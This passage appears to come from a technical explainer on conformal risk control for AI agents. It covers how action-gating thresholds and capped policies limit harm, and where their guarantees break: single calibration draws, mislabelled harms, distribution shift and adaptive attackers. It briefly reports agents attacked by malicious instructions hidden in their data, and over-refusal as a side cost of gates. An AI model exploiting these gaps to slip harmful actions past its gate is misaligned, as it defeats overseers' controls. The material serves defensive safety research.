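Limiting harm among executed actions directly is harder because that rate is not monotone. Suppose the lowest-scoring action in a set of ten is harmful and the other nine are harmless. A threshold that executes only the first gives a harm rate of 100%, and one that executes all ten gives 10%. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proved a limit for such cases that depends on the stability of the threshold. Let K be the largest number of places in the ranking by score that the threshold moves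 when the developer removes one case. If the developer chooses the most permissive threshold at which the observed rate meets the budget, the expected rate is at most

α + 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × (average K) / (n + 1)

With α = 5%, n = 999 and an average K of 2, the extra term is 0.38 percentage points. Angelopoulos expects K to be small when the score ranks cases well, and a developer can estimate the average K by resampling the calibration data.

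### Limiting how far a new policy may move

A gate accepts or rejects single actions. When training produces a new policy, a developer may instead want to know how much of the change to accept. A KL penalty limits the change on average, but its coefficient has no fixed relation to harm. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use the likelihood ratio, which is the new policy's probability of an action divided by that of a trusted policy. With π for the new policy, π₀ for the trusted one and B for the cap, the deployed policy is

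π_B(a) = min(π(a), B × π₀(a)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A small B gives back the trusted policy, and a large B gives the new one. Suppose routine actions are never harmful, unusual ones are harmful 2% of the time and novel ones 30% of the time.

| Policy | Routine | Unusual | Novel | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.5% |
| B = 1 | 75% | 22.5% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
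| B = 5 | 54.5% | 36.4% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| B = 10 | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 5.7% |
| New | 30% | 20% | 50% | 15.4% |

With a budget of 5%, the operator could accept B = 5 but not B = 10. But the developer doesn't know these harm rates and has only records of the trusted policy's actions. Novel actions make up 1% of those records but 9.1% of the actions the policy would take at B = 5, so the past cases and the next one would not be exchangeable.

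The remedy is to count each past case in proportion to how much more often the candidate policy would produce it. At B = 5, a novel action in the records counts 9.1 times and a routine one 0.61 times. This is possible because the developer made the change and can calculate both probabilities, which is rarely true of changes in the outside world. The developer then requires that

(weighted share of harmful past cases) + (largest weight that the next action could have) ≤ α

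after scaling the weights to add up to one. The second term does the job of the added 1 in the simple rule, and it grows as the policy moves away. With 499 records and B = 5, it is about 9.1/(499 + 9.1), or 1.8%, compared with 0.2% for the trusted policy. An operator with a 1% budget would have to reject B = 5 even if no recorded action had been harmful.

Picking the boldest policy that looks safe is also risky, because that policy is likely to be one whose risk the data understate by chance. The harm rate also may not rise steadily with B. The algorithm therefore starts with the most cautious value of B, raises it step by step, and stops at the first value that fails the test, even if a bolder value seems safe.

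Prinster and colleagues proved that the expected harm is then at most α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε, where ε is the proportion by which B would change if the developer replaced one calibration case. With α = 5% and ε = 1%, the limit is 5.95%. The theorem assumes that the trusted policy already meets the budget and that the developer uses exact weights. Exact weights take too much computation after several rounds of training, so they used approximations in their experiments, which the theorem doesn't strictly cover.

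To run the capped policy, the software samples from the new policy, accepts each sample with probability min(1, B × π₀/π), and tries again after each rejection. At B = 5 in the example, it accepts all routine actions and 10% of novel ones, and needs about 1.8 attempts on average. The operator can change the budget without retraining either policy.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method in two main experiments:

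- In the first, a learner chose which records to add to its training data in three tasks, including predicting a robot arm's movements. The researchers had marked some records as off limits. With a budget of 20%, the method kept the share of forbidden choices at the limit while the learner's errors fell, in some cases further than without any control.
- In the second, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences in an artificial version of protein design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the design rules. Budgets above 60% slightly improved the best designs, probably because the model wasted fewer tries.

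These results support the claim that a system can be controlled without reducing its performance. However, forbidden records and invalid sequences only waste effort, and a budget of 60% is far higher than an operator would accept for real harm.

Another experiment used a related rule to remove doubtful claims from a language model's medical answers. Like the search over B, the rule accepts a threshold only if every more cautious threshold also meets the budget. At every budget tested, the share of false claims among those left was within the budget, and the rule kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

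### What the average leaves open

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. But the developer draws one set and uses its threshold every day. In the example with 499 cases and a 1% budget, if no two actions share a score, about 44% of calibration sets lead to a threshold with a true harm rate above 1%, and about 13% to one above 1.5%. At 10,000 actions a day, a rate of 1.5% means 150 harmful actions a day until somebody recalibrates, and the developer can't tell from the calibration data whether their threshold is one of these.

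An operator can ask for more certainty, but the system will then block more actions. To be 95% sure that the true rate is at most 1%, the developer could allow only one harmful executed case among the 499 instead of four.

The average also covers different kinds of action. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 daily actions are payments. All 100 permitted harmful actions could be payments, making one payment in five harmful while the overall rate is still 1%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) addresses this for agents that call software tools by setting separate risk budgets for parts of each call, such as its target and its credentials. The researchers replayed recorded runs of six leading models under attack from malicious instructions hidden in the agent's data. Across eight new conditions, the separate thresholds always met their budgets, while a single shared threshold met them 42.5 percentage points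 less often. No attack succeeded under the new conditions, but the system intervened unnecessarily in 30.6% of cases.

Several hazards can share one threshold if the risk of each falls as the threshold becomes stricter. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the developer can calculate a threshold for each hazard and use the strictest. This method doesn't work for over-refusal, which rises as the threshold becomes stricter. If no threshold keeps both harm and over-refusal within acceptable limits, calibration can't produce one.

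### Harm that the labels miss

The proof assumes the labels are correct. If labellers miss one harmful action in five, and the missed ones have similar scores to the rest, a measured rate of 1% means a true rate of 1.25%. Feng and colleagues evaluated CORA partly with an automated judge. For two of the three kinds of harm, the judge was instructed to treat an action as safe if the evidence was insufficient. Their labels also depend only on the current step, not on what follows. This avoids using information that the gate wouldn't have, but a series of steps that each look harmless can leak private data with no step labelled harmful.

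Rare, severe harms are the hardest to cover. If one action in 10,000 is catastrophic, a calibration set of 499 cases has a 95% chance of containing none. The rule still limits the combined rate of all harms, but with so few cases it can't establish any rate below 0.2%.

The loss can also measure harm in money, up to a maximum M, which then replaces the added 1 in the rule. To keep the average loss at $1 per action when a single loss can reach $10,000, the developer needs at least 9,999 cases. One loss of $10,000 still affects the average as much as 100 losses of $100. To limit large losses separately, the developer can count any loss above a chosen size as 1 and any other loss as 0, then apply the simple rule.

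Some risk managers prefer to limit the average of the worst few per cent of losses, a measure called conditional value at risk. Angelopoulos and colleagues left open whether their kind of guarantee can cover this measure, but they cite a method by Snell and others that limits it with high probability over the draw of calibration data. Any method still needs data on catastrophes, because a calibration set without any contains almost no information about how the risk model scores them.

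### When conditions change

Exchangeability fails when the agent's work after deployment differs from the calibration cases. "Decoupling Solving from Abstention" shows that expected harm then rises by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of calibration and deployment cases, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If 3% of tomorrow's actions come from a new app and the rest are as before, that distance is at most 3%. With a 1% limit on expected harm, the harm rate could then reach about 4% if every action in the new app were harmful and the gate executed them all.

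When developers know how the mix of cases has changed, they can weight the calibration cases, as they can when the policy changes. If an app accounts for 5% of the calibration set and 20% of current use, each of its cases gets a weight of four. Feng and colleagues include such weights for apps. The full guarantee then holds only if the weights are correct and the same action in the same situation is as likely to be harmful as before. Weighting can't help with an app that never appeared in the calibration set.

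Steps within one task also depend on each other, since a wrong tap takes the agent to a screen it would not otherwise have reached. Feng and colleagues keep all the steps of a task in the same data split so that near-copies don't appear in both calibration and test data. This makes the measured rate more realistic but does not make successive steps exchangeable.

Another option is to keep adjusting the threshold, making it stricter after errors and looser after a run without them. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared a fixed threshold with an adaptive one on language tasks such as finding names in text. When the data drifted over time, the fixed threshold exceeded its error limit in 15 of 25 settings and the adaptive one in 1 of 25. On an entirely different dataset, both exceeded the limit for the answers they gave in 14 of 16 runs. The models' error rates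 there were between 40% and 84%, and the limit was 10%, so only a system that refused nearly every question could have met it. Adaptation also requires someone to find out soon after each action whether it was an error, which is often impossible for harms such as a privacy leak.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) describes a rule meant to stay within the budget at every moment of a changing stream. The researchers tested it with a 5% budget for wrong answers to school mathematics problems. On two shifted streams, standard conformal risk control exceeded the budget in all ten runs, with final error rates of 5.4% and 14.6%. The new rule stayed within the budget in every run. This test and the adaptive one measured wrong answers, which are much easier to check than harm.

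Attackers cause a different kind of change. They look for harmful actions that the risk model scores as safe, so their requests are not a random sample of any data the developer could have calibrated on. Angelopoulos and colleagues let the developer define a set of alterations to each case, such as small changes to an image, and calibrate on the worst of them. The guarantee then holds against an attacker who stays within that set.
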